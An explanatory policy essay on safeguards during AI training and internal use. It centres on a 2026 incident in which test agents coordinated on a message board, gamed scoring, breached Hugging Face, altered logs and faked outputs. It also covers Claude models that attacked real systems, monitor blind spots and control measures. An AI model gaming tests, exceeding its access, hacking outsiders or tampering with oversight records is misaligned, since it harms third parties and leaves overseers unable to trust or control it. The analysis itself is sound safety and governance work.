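*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found in the agents' records. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

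According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained access to an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and to accounts on several other services. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI found no effect on its products or its customers' data.

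OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the message board, but they decided the test could continue. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

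The incident shows that an unreleased model can do real damage to other organizations, but not that it can cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it, since nobody has reported deaths or losses anywhere near hundreds of billions of dollars. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* calls it a warning shot and predicts more significant incidents. The prediction is plausible because OpenAI rated its next major model Critical for cybersecurity within weeks. But the severity of a future incident would depend on the model's task as well as its ability. Agents looking for test answers have a reason to break into a company that might store them, but little reason to attack a power station.

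The incident also does not show that the models had a larger plan against people. OpenAI had given them a hacking task, and the agents joined the attack mostly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could game it. They tried to disguise their cheating, but Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some agents read the message board and declined to take part.

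After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that 15 outside systems downloaded and ran.

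These incidents differed from OpenAI's because Claude did not have to break out of its test environment. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left it online. Anthropic therefore first described the failure as closer to an operational mistake than an alignment problem.

In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and added a fourth incident, from January 2026. Researchers had rerun the models from various points in the original records, changing the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when it was clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no coordination between copies, no attempt to evade oversight and no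 goal beyond the assigned exercise.

Anthropic's figures also show why a company with few users can still be at risk from its own models. The first three incidents involved six of the runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. If that rate held elsewhere, a developer that ran ten such tests a day would expect a bad run about every six years. A developer that ran 10,000 a day would expect one every two or three days, even if only a handful of trusted employees started them. The rate will vary widely, particularly because all of Anthropic's cases involved the same kind of faulty environment, but the number of runs matters more here than the number of users.

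Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that basic engineering practices would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. Khlaaf thinks stories about rogue machines distract from this, and that attributing autonomy or intent to the models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, similarly objects to describing the agents as a civilization or a conspiracy, and considers inadequate safeguards the real danger.

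Khlaaf and Olson disagree with OpenAI about the cause of the incident, but their criticism supports early safeguards. If OpenAI neglected basic engineering, the remedy is to do that engineering before testing dangerous models. The disagreement matters more when a developer has to choose between safeguards, because Khlaaf's explanation supports better isolation, while Anthropic's also supports better training. Anthropic's experiments suggest that both are necessary. In a simulated test that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Isolation would have protected outsiders from all three models, but the newer models were less dangerous when isolation failed.

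Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta has said that its models hacked real systems during testing before release, Axios reports. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The incidents vary widely, and an agent that fakes a result may harm nobody outside the company.

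### Sabotage and the pace of research

The evidence is weaker for the two remaining dangers, sabotage of future models and research that moves too fast for people to oversee. Stix and colleagues are particularly concerned about a company using a misaligned model to do AI research. Delaney and colleagues warn that the effects of sabotage could build up over several generations of models.

No company has reported that a model deliberately sabotaged its successor in this way. In the Hugging Face incident, however, agents tried to interfere with the evidence about their own behaviour. They altered some logs of their actions, although the investigators did not see them change the main records. More than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained faked outputs. The faked outputs they saw were all easy-to-notice trials, far from a successful cover-up, but the incident makes tampering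 with safety evidence less speculative than it was in 2025.

Training can also make a model's behaviour worse without any sabotage. OpenAI found that agents in one training run increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that the training sometimes rewarded them for it. That run contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A model can therefore learn bad behaviour during training and cause harm during testing, before the company decides whether to release it.

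Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about superintelligence, reject much of this approach. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written before the incident, they argue that AI's risks are "realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". They believe a new ability affects society only after a long chain of events, which gives people many opportunities to intervene.

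The Hugging Face incident is a counterexample to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim if "deployed" means released to customers. They could reply that a company deploys an agent whenever it runs the agent with a route to outside systems, even in a test. That definition would answer the counterexample, but deployment would then begin with the first such test, which is when proponents of early safeguards want protection to begin.

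Their objection to fears about automated research is stronger. They do not expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove the outside obstacles to building and using powerful AI. A shortage of chips, for instance, would hold back even a very fast automated researcher.

People could lose track of what AI systems are doing long before those systems become superintelligent. In July, agents found a general way to cheat on OpenAI's test within four hours. After first seeing a message board, OpenAI took nearly two months to understand what the agents were doing. Cheating on a test is much easier than running a research programme, and clearer communication would have shortened OpenAI's delay. Still, a company whose agents can change their approach several times a day cannot rely on staff who take weeks to connect the warnings.

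Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control AI systems without first aligning them, and that such control does not seem especially hard. OpenAI's experience partly supports them, since its own analysis suggests that ordinary monitoring would have given it time to act. But the agents used several previously unknown flaws, so controlling such models takes more than checking for known problems.

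According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, METR worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic to study what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies that built them. For this work, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing an evil Claude and looking for ways to start an unauthorized copy of the model without getting caught. Such exercises can reveal weaknesses in a company's defences, but they do not show how likely a real model is to try this.

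### How far internal models are ahead

A model acquires its abilities in training, so it can reach a capability threshold before its release. It is harder to tell how far the best internal models are ahead of public ones, because companies rarely say when they started using a model internally.

Delaney and colleagues collected some of the known dates:

| Model | Known period before release or announcement |
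|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About six months of internal use and safety testing |
| GPT-5 | At least three weeks, the time for which METR had access |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Six weeks, from 24 February to 7 April 2026 |

The GPT-5 figure is a minimum, since OpenAI may have used the model for longer than METR did. The table is therefore only weak evidence that the gap has shrunk.

A gap of a few weeks also matters more when models improve quickly. At the two growth rates METR estimated for time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete increases by about 25% or 39% in six weeks. These gains are moderate, but progress is uneven, and a single new model can be far better than the last one at something dangerous.

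Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to make it generally available, because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. The public therefore did not get the same abilities after six weeks, even though the model was no longer secret.

A company may also never release a given model. OpenAI first described the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack as even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and later as comparable to it in scale. A rule that applied only when OpenAI prepared a model for release would never have covered this prototype.

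Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that greatly speed up AI research, since doing so would help their competitors. That would widen the gap between internal and released models and make the internal ones more attractive to thieves. But companies also lose revenue when they don't sell their best models. Whether they release a model will probably depend on how much it is worth to them for research compared with what it could earn as a product.

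Requiring safeguards before release can lengthen the time a company uses a dangerous model internally before releasing it. Suppose a company has used a model in-house for six weeks and then needs six more to build protections against malicious customers. If staff keep using the model as before, the rule doubles the period of internal use before release. OpenAI partly avoided this problem with Astra by restricting the model's internal use as well as delaying its release.

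### Whether release safeguards are enough

Some protections designed for customers do not address internal risks. Account bans and filters for dangerous questions, for instance, do not stop either a coding agent that tampers with a safety test or someone who has stolen the weights.

The third premise is too strong when applied to harmful actions by the model itself. Several release safeguards would probably have helped in July if OpenAI had applied them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a new evaluation of how readily a model compromises computer systems during the same hacking test. Using the software and instructions that normally surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce this behaviour more than 100-fold. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

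Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own incidents. The filters it uses to prevent hacking with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three cases it analysed in depth. Another system, which blocks dangerous actions by coding agents, would have stopped two of them.

Both companies had left such protections off partly to measure the models' full ability. But neither a sealed test environment nor a monitor that alerts staff without blocking anything would interfere with that measurement. A more accurate premise is that safeguards a company applies only at release leave the earlier stages unprotected.

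OpenAI's estimates may also be optimistic. The company used lessons from the incident to improve its monitor's ability to spot this type of behaviour, an advantage the monitor would not have against a new kind of attack. METR and Redwood Research did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, because their agreement with the company covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

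Anthropic's results are a further reason for caution, because its new monitors for sabotage and extreme recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the targets were simulated, which led the monitor, itself an AI system, to conclude that no real harm was occurring. A safeguard that depends on a model's own explanation can fail when that explanation is wrong, even if the model is not trying to deceive anyone.

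The gap in coverage was in the rules as well as in practice. OpenAI requires misalignment safeguards at High capability only for large-scale internal deployment, and testing a research prototype is doubtful as an example of that. Stein-Perlman had already complained on ailabwatch that only cyber capabilities clearly triggered these safeguards, and wanted a High rating for self-improvement to trigger them too. The proposal seems right, since a model that can greatly speed up AI research will probably have access to the code and data for its successors.

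In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) find a similar pattern in the law, where most obligations begin when a company releases a system. They note that developers often configure models differently for their own staff, give those models more access and use them for higher-stakes work. Protections that are adequate for customers' use of a model may therefore not be enough when employees use it. After the incident, Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that the hack had been a matter of time and exposed a huge blind spot in AI policy.

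In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. When it rated Astra Critical, OpenAI said that the danger of misaligned actions applied to internal development as well as release.

### Whether the benefits justify the cost

Early safeguards can be expensive. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. The company reported significant costs and delays to its research.

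Some of the delayed work may have been useful for safety. Alignment researchers need access to the newest models, sometimes in versions without the usual refusals. If a company makes these models hard to use, it may take longer to find out how they misbehave. OpenAI responded by moving safety and alignment work to its more secure environments first. This should reduce the loss, but researchers still have to wait for the move and may be unable to run some experiments under the new controls.

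The loss also depends on what else slows down. If a company delays both its safety research and its work on more capable models by a month, its safety research is no further behind its models than before. The company is worse off only if other work continues, in-house or at its competitors. Competition is a greater problem for a developer that stops altogether.

Delaying a release also keeps the new model from people outside the company who could use it for defence. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, responded to the incident by calling for every defender to have broad access to AI. This is a good reason not to keep useful models in-house for longer than necessary, but it is not a reason to skip isolating a hacking test or protecting the weights. Neither safeguard needs to delay a release for long if the company prepares in advance.

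The costs and benefits of safeguards also differ between a company and the public. Suppose early safeguards delay a model at a cost of $140 million and halve the chance of a disaster that would do $200 billion of damage. For society, they are worth the money if the chance of disaster without them exceeds 0.14%. But a company that expected to pay for only a twentieth of the damage, perhaps because it would go bankrupt first, would not break even until the chance reached 2.8%. Between those two figures, a company that considered only its own finances would reject safeguards that were worth having for society.

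Nobody knows the real probabilities, so this kind of calculation cannot justify every precaution, but it strongly supports those that take little effort. Anthropic acknowledged that checking all routes to the internet before the tests began, and watching the logs as they ran, would have helped reveal its mistake. OpenAI already had monitors that it could have extended to its hacking tests. Such measures would be worth taking even if severe harm were very unlikely, because they would also prevent smaller incidents like the ones in July.

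The case for more burdensome measures, such as holding back a large training run, depends much more on what the model can do. A developer has little reason to delay a model that is far below every capability threshold. The case for delay is stronger when the model can break into well-defended systems without help, and strongest when the developer also has evidence that its existing controls have failed, as OpenAI did by late July.

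Developers also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. METR concedes that transparency can conflict with security, and that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives a company some protection. A disloyal employee would find a detailed account of how the company monitors its staff useful. For that reason, Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies give regulators this information in confidence.

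These are reasons to limit what a company publishes, not to go without safeguards. METR suggests that developers disclose their rules for making decisions and managing risks, but delay revealing a dangerous ability when necessary, as security researchers do with software flaws. It also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether a company follows its rules.

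Some outside scrutiny is necessary because the public has few other ways to learn of trouble inside a developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that policymakers cannot measure or govern these risks without more information. Even the victims of an incident may not know about it. When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents, it had reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

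## What safeguards apply during training and internal use

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a High model and during development for a Critical model. OpenAI must also apply security controls to a High model during development. If the model is High in cybersecurity, large-scale use inside the company also requires safeguards against misalignment.

| Threshold | Training and testing | Internal deployment | External deployment |
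|---|---|---|---|
| High, biology and chemistry | Security controls | Security controls | Security controls and misuse safeguards |
| High, cybersecurity | Security controls | Security controls, plus misalignment safeguards if the deployment is large-scale | Security controls and misuse safeguards |
| High, AI self-improvement | Security controls | Security controls | Security controls |
| Critical, any area | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, then those safeguards | The same safeguards | The same safeguards |

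OpenAI would probably have to do more than the self-improvement row indicates. A general rule in the framework calls for adequate safeguards before the company deploys any High system, and the framework covers significant agents that only employees use. But unlike the cybersecurity row, the rule does not name particular safeguards for those agents.

### How OpenAI judges whether safeguards are enough

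Staff first list the plausible ways a model could cause severe harm. For each one, they choose a safeguard, a way to measure how well it works, and a minimum result. They put these in a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or call for stronger safeguards or a more limited deployment.

For a misaligned model, OpenAI lists five claims that could show the risk is low enough:

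- the model cannot carry out the harm by itself;
- it applies human values reliably, even in new situations;
- it follows instructions that rule out the harm;
- people and other AI systems would catch harmful actions in time;
- the surrounding system gives it no means of doing the harm.

Each plausible route to severe harm needs at least one of these claims, with evidence. Staff can test oversight, for example, by training a model to misbehave, or by playing the part of a misbehaving model themselves, and counting how often the monitors notice. They can test the surrounding system with "canary evaluations", in which the model faces a simpler, weaker version of the company's security controls. If the model cannot defeat the weaker version, the real controls will probably hold. A model that does defeat it gives the company warning, before the real controls fail, that its safety margin is shrinking.

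The framework does not set pass marks for these tests. For instance, it says monitors should catch harmful behaviour at a "high recall rate", which could mean 90% or 99.9%. OpenAI has to choose a figure for each deployment, and outsiders cannot tell from the framework whether that figure is demanding.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI deployed it without the misalignment safeguards that the company's framework required. If that is true, OpenAI probably also broke California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

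OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were needed only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The company did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability, and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The disputed words are in two neighbouring columns of the framework's table. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The risk column says that a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise OpenAI's ability to deal with every other risk. OpenAI treated this mention of long-range autonomy as a condition for requiring the safeguards.

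That reading makes some sense, because a model that needs constant direction is less likely to evade the company's controls. But the framework covers long-range autonomy separately in its Research Categories, where it suggests a report on misalignment safeguards for any High model with this ability. If the cybersecurity requirement also depends on long-range autonomy, it adds little to that provision. The Midas Project's reading gives the requirement a separate purpose and is closer to the text.

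OpenAI could have accepted that the requirement applied, rather than narrowing it, and used the same evidence to argue in a Safeguards Report that GPT-5.3-Codex met it because the model could not act autonomously. That inability is the first of the five claims that can satisfy the misalignment standard.

If long-range autonomy triggers the requirement, OpenAI doesn't have to apply safeguards until it finds that a model has this ability, but if a lack of autonomy is a way of meeting the requirement, OpenAI has to show that the model lacks it. The difference mattered for GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and expert judgment.

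OpenAI was more cautious about cybersecurity than about autonomy. It lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. If OpenAI had applied the same standard to autonomy, it would have had to rule out long-range autonomy with some confidence or add the safeguards.

"Large-scale" is vague too. It could mean the number of employees using a model, the number of agents running, or how much of the company's infrastructure those agents can reach. By August 2026, OpenAI's agents were working more hours than its researchers, which is large-scale on any reasonable reading. A coding model that 50 engineers try for a week is harder to classify.

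OpenAI had some time to settle these questions. Two months before the release, the brief Bloomberg item *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025) reported that the company was already planning as though new models could pose a High risk. A company that finds two readings of one of its rules could apply the stricter one until it has amended the text. Otherwise, the company decides which reading is right even though the looser one saves it time and money, and the public finds out only after the model is in use.

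The monitoring rules OpenAI announced in August 2026 have a clearer trigger. They apply to all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Staff may still disagree about whether a model is as capable as Sol, but they do not have to measure its autonomy first.

### Three stages with different protections

OpenAI's account of its three stages, published on 18 November 2026, explains why it relies on different safeguards at each one. During research, OpenAI depends mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Research models have not finished their safety training, and they take huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually. Some experiments are also much larger than ordinary use, such as one in which OpenAI had 10,000 agents work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question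 in the mathematics of fluids.

Once employees take the model out of isolation for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). From then on, safety depends more on alignment, automatic filters and monitoring. A model must pass a safety review, which also covers its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage.

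### Security controls and limits on staff access

Security controls mainly address theft. For models with High capability, OpenAI's framework calls for encryption, separated networks, security staff on call around the clock and regular outside audits. Under the framework, employees should have access only to what their jobs require, from company-managed devices, and the company should log and review that access. More than one person must approve changes to critical infrastructure.

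These limits help protect against both disloyal employees and hackers who steal an employee's login. In either case, one account should not be enough to copy the weights or switch off a safeguard.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include a cap on how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights. Because the weights are so large, the cap makes copying them slow. If the cap were one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy two terabytes of weights. The cap does not stop the theft, but it gives security staff a long time to notice it.

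### Isolation during training

Isolation limits what a model can affect if it misbehaves or someone takes control of it. OpenAI now says the responsible way to train a frontier model is without an internet connection. It uses three barriers: a sandbox that restricts what the model can do, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster of computers off from the internet.

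Several barriers are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. If three barriers each had an independent 1% chance of failing, all three would fail together one time in a million. If a single fault also had a 0.1% chance of disabling all three, the total risk would be about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from that shared fault.

OpenAI has removed some services shared between workloads and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when nobody needs them. It designed the new network controls so that one compromised workload or service would not by itself open a route to the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models continually test the barriers. This makes sense because weaker models might miss flaws that the model in training could find.

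### Monitoring and its cost

Monitoring is meant to detect harm that other safeguards fail to prevent. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on frontier training runs and models that employees were using, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. The August rules closed much of this gap, and for Astra they covered all use with tools, including employees' everyday work. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all output from frontier models in research and internal deployment.

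The system first uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. It passes anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

Monitoring in stages is necessary because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day and ten involve serious misbehaviour. A detector that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. If a second check dismisses 99% of these, staff have about ten false alarms to examine alongside the real cases.

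OpenAI says monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored model (inference). The overhead is a smaller share of total training compute, because training also includes updating the weights. If a training run used $60 million of computing to generate the model's attempts at tasks and $40 million to update its weights, monitoring every attempt would add $12 million, or 12% of the original $100 million. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

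The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the work, which is the right default when an agent might be attacking something.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The system works even if researchers have not built a stop function into their own programs, and it also halts output if the Control Room itself fails. An agent could still run for about an hour after the first sign of trouble if the alert and the staff's decision each took the full 30 minutes.

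An incident at OpenAI on 20 September shows how long the decision to stop work can take. The monitoring system detected within 15 minutes that an agent in training had gained limited access to the internet, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. Yet OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work, 日本時事新聞 reports. A faster off switch would have saved little of that time. OpenAI's current rule should help more, because the system now stops work automatically when it detects that a research model has reached the internet.

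OpenAI has some evidence that better monitoring works. Earlier in 2026, it used a new monitor to replay a small set of cases in which a model used inside the company had taken misaligned actions. The new monitor caught considerably more of them than earlier monitoring, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be of low severity. But staff already knew about these cases, so the test could not show how well the monitor would detect a new kind of misbehaviour.

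The investigators also rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which Pachocki has acknowledged OpenAI can depend on less and less. The detectors for internal activity may make up for some of this loss, since they can work even when the model writes nothing down.

Even so, the decline weakens the claim that oversight would catch harmful actions in time. A developer that relied heavily on that claim in 2025 now needs stronger isolation or better evidence of alignment to reach the same level of safety.

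### Evidence of alignment

Evidence of alignment matters most when employees start using a model outside isolation. Before then, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around safety or security restrictions and how easy it is to monitor. OpenAI also replays records of employees' past coding work, replacing the old model with the new one, to see how the new model behaves on realistic tasks.

After a model passes, OpenAI still applies the same filters against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public. Employees who use its coding tool, Codex, must by default also use a checker that sends potentially dangerous actions back to them.

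OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the evidence into fixed tests for known risks, observation during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers look for bad behaviour. The three are useful together because they have different weaknesses. A model may detect a fixed test and behave well for that reason. Observing real work partly avoids this, but the behaviour that matters most may be too rare to appear. Auditors can search for rare behaviour, but they may not think of the situation that would reveal it.

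Training can also make safety tests less reliable as evidence. If a company penalizes a model whenever it fails a test for deception, the model may become more honest, or it may only learn to pass the test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outsiders cannot easily tell which has happened when a company reports good results. Developers could make such results more convincing by keeping some tests out of training and letting outside researchers design them.

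### Safety cases for training

A Safeguards Report usually supports a decision to deploy a model. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) argues that developers should have to complete similar structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organized argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Such an argument is harder to make about training because the model keeps changing. A case based on Monday's checkpoint may be wrong by Friday if the model has learned to use a new tool or to exploit its grader. The argument therefore has to cover the model's likely progress, and someone has to keep checking its assumptions.

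OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, isolation and monitoring. For example, staff should look for faulty training tasks that reward cheating and check whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognizes a test. They should also keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, which would make it harder for an agent to hide what it had done.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes several checks that OpenAI's guidelines place on people who want to continue a training run. Someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. A group of senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then reviews the case, and any one of them can stop the run.

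This veto is stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's role under the framework, since leadership can overrule or bypass that group. A head of safety could block a training run even if no one else doubted it. However, everyone with a veto is an executive whose company loses money when training stops. The dissenting report may be most useful as a written record, because an executive who ignored a specific warning would find it hard to claim later that nobody had foreseen the problem.

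Under the guidelines, an approved run should also stop automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case. Leaders who oversee training are accountable for the safety case and for any incident, and OpenAI considers this when assessing their performance.

The proposal is not yet a binding rule. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power. In September, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and working on a framework to codify them.

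Cotra says more broadly that companies do not make standardized claims about risk that others can clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. So an auditor could confirm that OpenAI had written a safety case and a dissenting report without being able to say whether the run was safe. A written case does at least let a reviewer identify the company's assumptions.

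### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind require

Anthropic's policy uses stages less. The company plans to keep its ASL-3 protections, which include securing the weights before any release, for models that can help with known weapons. For models that could commit sabotage, it relies on an overall argument about the risk. The policy has no equivalent of OpenAI's cybersecurity requirement because it sets no cyber threshold.

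Anthropic has sometimes added a check before internal deployment. In February 2026, it held a 24-hour alignment review for the first time before giving staff wide access to a model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A day is long enough to run many automated tests and discover obvious problems, but probably too short to find behaviour that appears only in long projects or after thousands of hours of use.

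In November, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), pledging that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. This should give people more time to study the model before it helps build the next one. Amodei acknowledges that 14 days is much shorter than the period of more than 60 days the essay also discusses. In *Today's AI safety posts*, the software developer Reece (2026) writes that even this delay would help prevent a runaway loop of self-improvement.

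The two-week delay would matter more as progress sped up. It is a tenth of the time between model generations if each takes 20 weeks, but half if each takes four, the pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. But the pledge covers only one use of the model. Employees could still give it other work during the 14 days, so Anthropic would need other safeguards to protect its own systems from the model.

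Google DeepMind's main check on internal use also concerns AI research. In September 2025, the company said it would extend its safety case reviews, which it already did before release, to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its critical levels for advanced AI research. OpenAI's table instead calls for specific internal safeguards when a model is rated High in cybersecurity.

Each company's trigger leaves out the ability that the other's covers, and a developer should probably require misalignment safeguards for either ability. Google DeepMind's rule also depends on the term "large-scale", so it could lead to the same kind of argument that GPT-5.3-Codex did.

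### Outside assessors

Most of these safeguards are hard to check from outside, because the evidence consists of private logs, unreleased models and security details. METR tried to get around this problem in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model. The companies approved which non-public information METR could publish.

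OpenAI has since brought assessors into the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of models) and Transluce (a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems). They are to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models.

Working on site should help assessors test claims they cannot verify from a published report. For instance, they could compare a monitor's alerts with the underlying records or ask employees whether they follow the pause rule. The protocols provide a secure place to work and cover discussions with employees, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and the publication of results.

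The assessors' independence will depend heavily on how those protocols work in practice. OpenAI set up the programme and controls access to its systems, so an assessor that wants to return has some reason to avoid a serious dispute. Rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods can reduce this pressure. It matters even more that assessors can publish unwelcome conclusions, with enough of the evidence for readers to judge them. METR could not provide that much evidence in its assessment of Anthropic.

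## When development must stop: the case of OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's rule for halting development of Critical models first became relevant in August 2026, when tests suggested that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI later released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

### What the halt rule requires

In its table of thresholds, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet "a Critical standard". A separate passage requires the company to have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk while it develops a Critical model. OpenAI can therefore end the halt by writing a specification, but it must have sufficient safeguards in operation when it resumes development.

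The framework does not define "development". The word could cover only training that makes a model more capable, or it could also cover tests, safety training and everyday use by employees, and even work on the model's successors. If the rule stopped all of this, OpenAI could not test the model or train it to refuse attacks, and it needs to do both to design good safeguards. But stopping only capability training would not be enough, because a model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous whenever it runs with tools, even if nobody is changing its weights. A sensible rule would stop capability training and ordinary internal use, and allow safety work in isolation.

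"Specified" is an easy requirement to meet. OpenAI does not have to publish the specification, show it to an outsider or test it before work resumes. It could also write the specification years in advance. If OpenAI had done so in 2025, a model that reached Critical in 2026 would not have halted development, and the company would only have had to apply the standard. The rule therefore mainly penalizes a lack of preparation. That is reasonable, since a company that already knows how to contain a model has less reason to stop, but a weak standard would make the rule almost useless. The framework's appendix of example safeguards covers only the High standard.

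Whether safeguards are sufficient is a matter of judgment. The Safety Advisory Group has to be confident that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, given the model's abilities, the harm it could do, the strength of the safeguards and the baseline risk from other developers' models.

### From the first warning to release

Critics raised the halt rule before OpenAI did, over a different model. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (25 July 2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that the model behind the Hugging Face breach seemed to meet the Critical criteria for cybersecurity. He asked whether OpenAI would have Critical-standard safeguards before going any further. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models reached the Critical level on a plain reading of the framework. OpenAI has not adopted that view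 and describes Astra as the first model it has placed at that level.

OpenAI first paused work in response to the breach itself, which did not involve Astra. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some of Astra's training.

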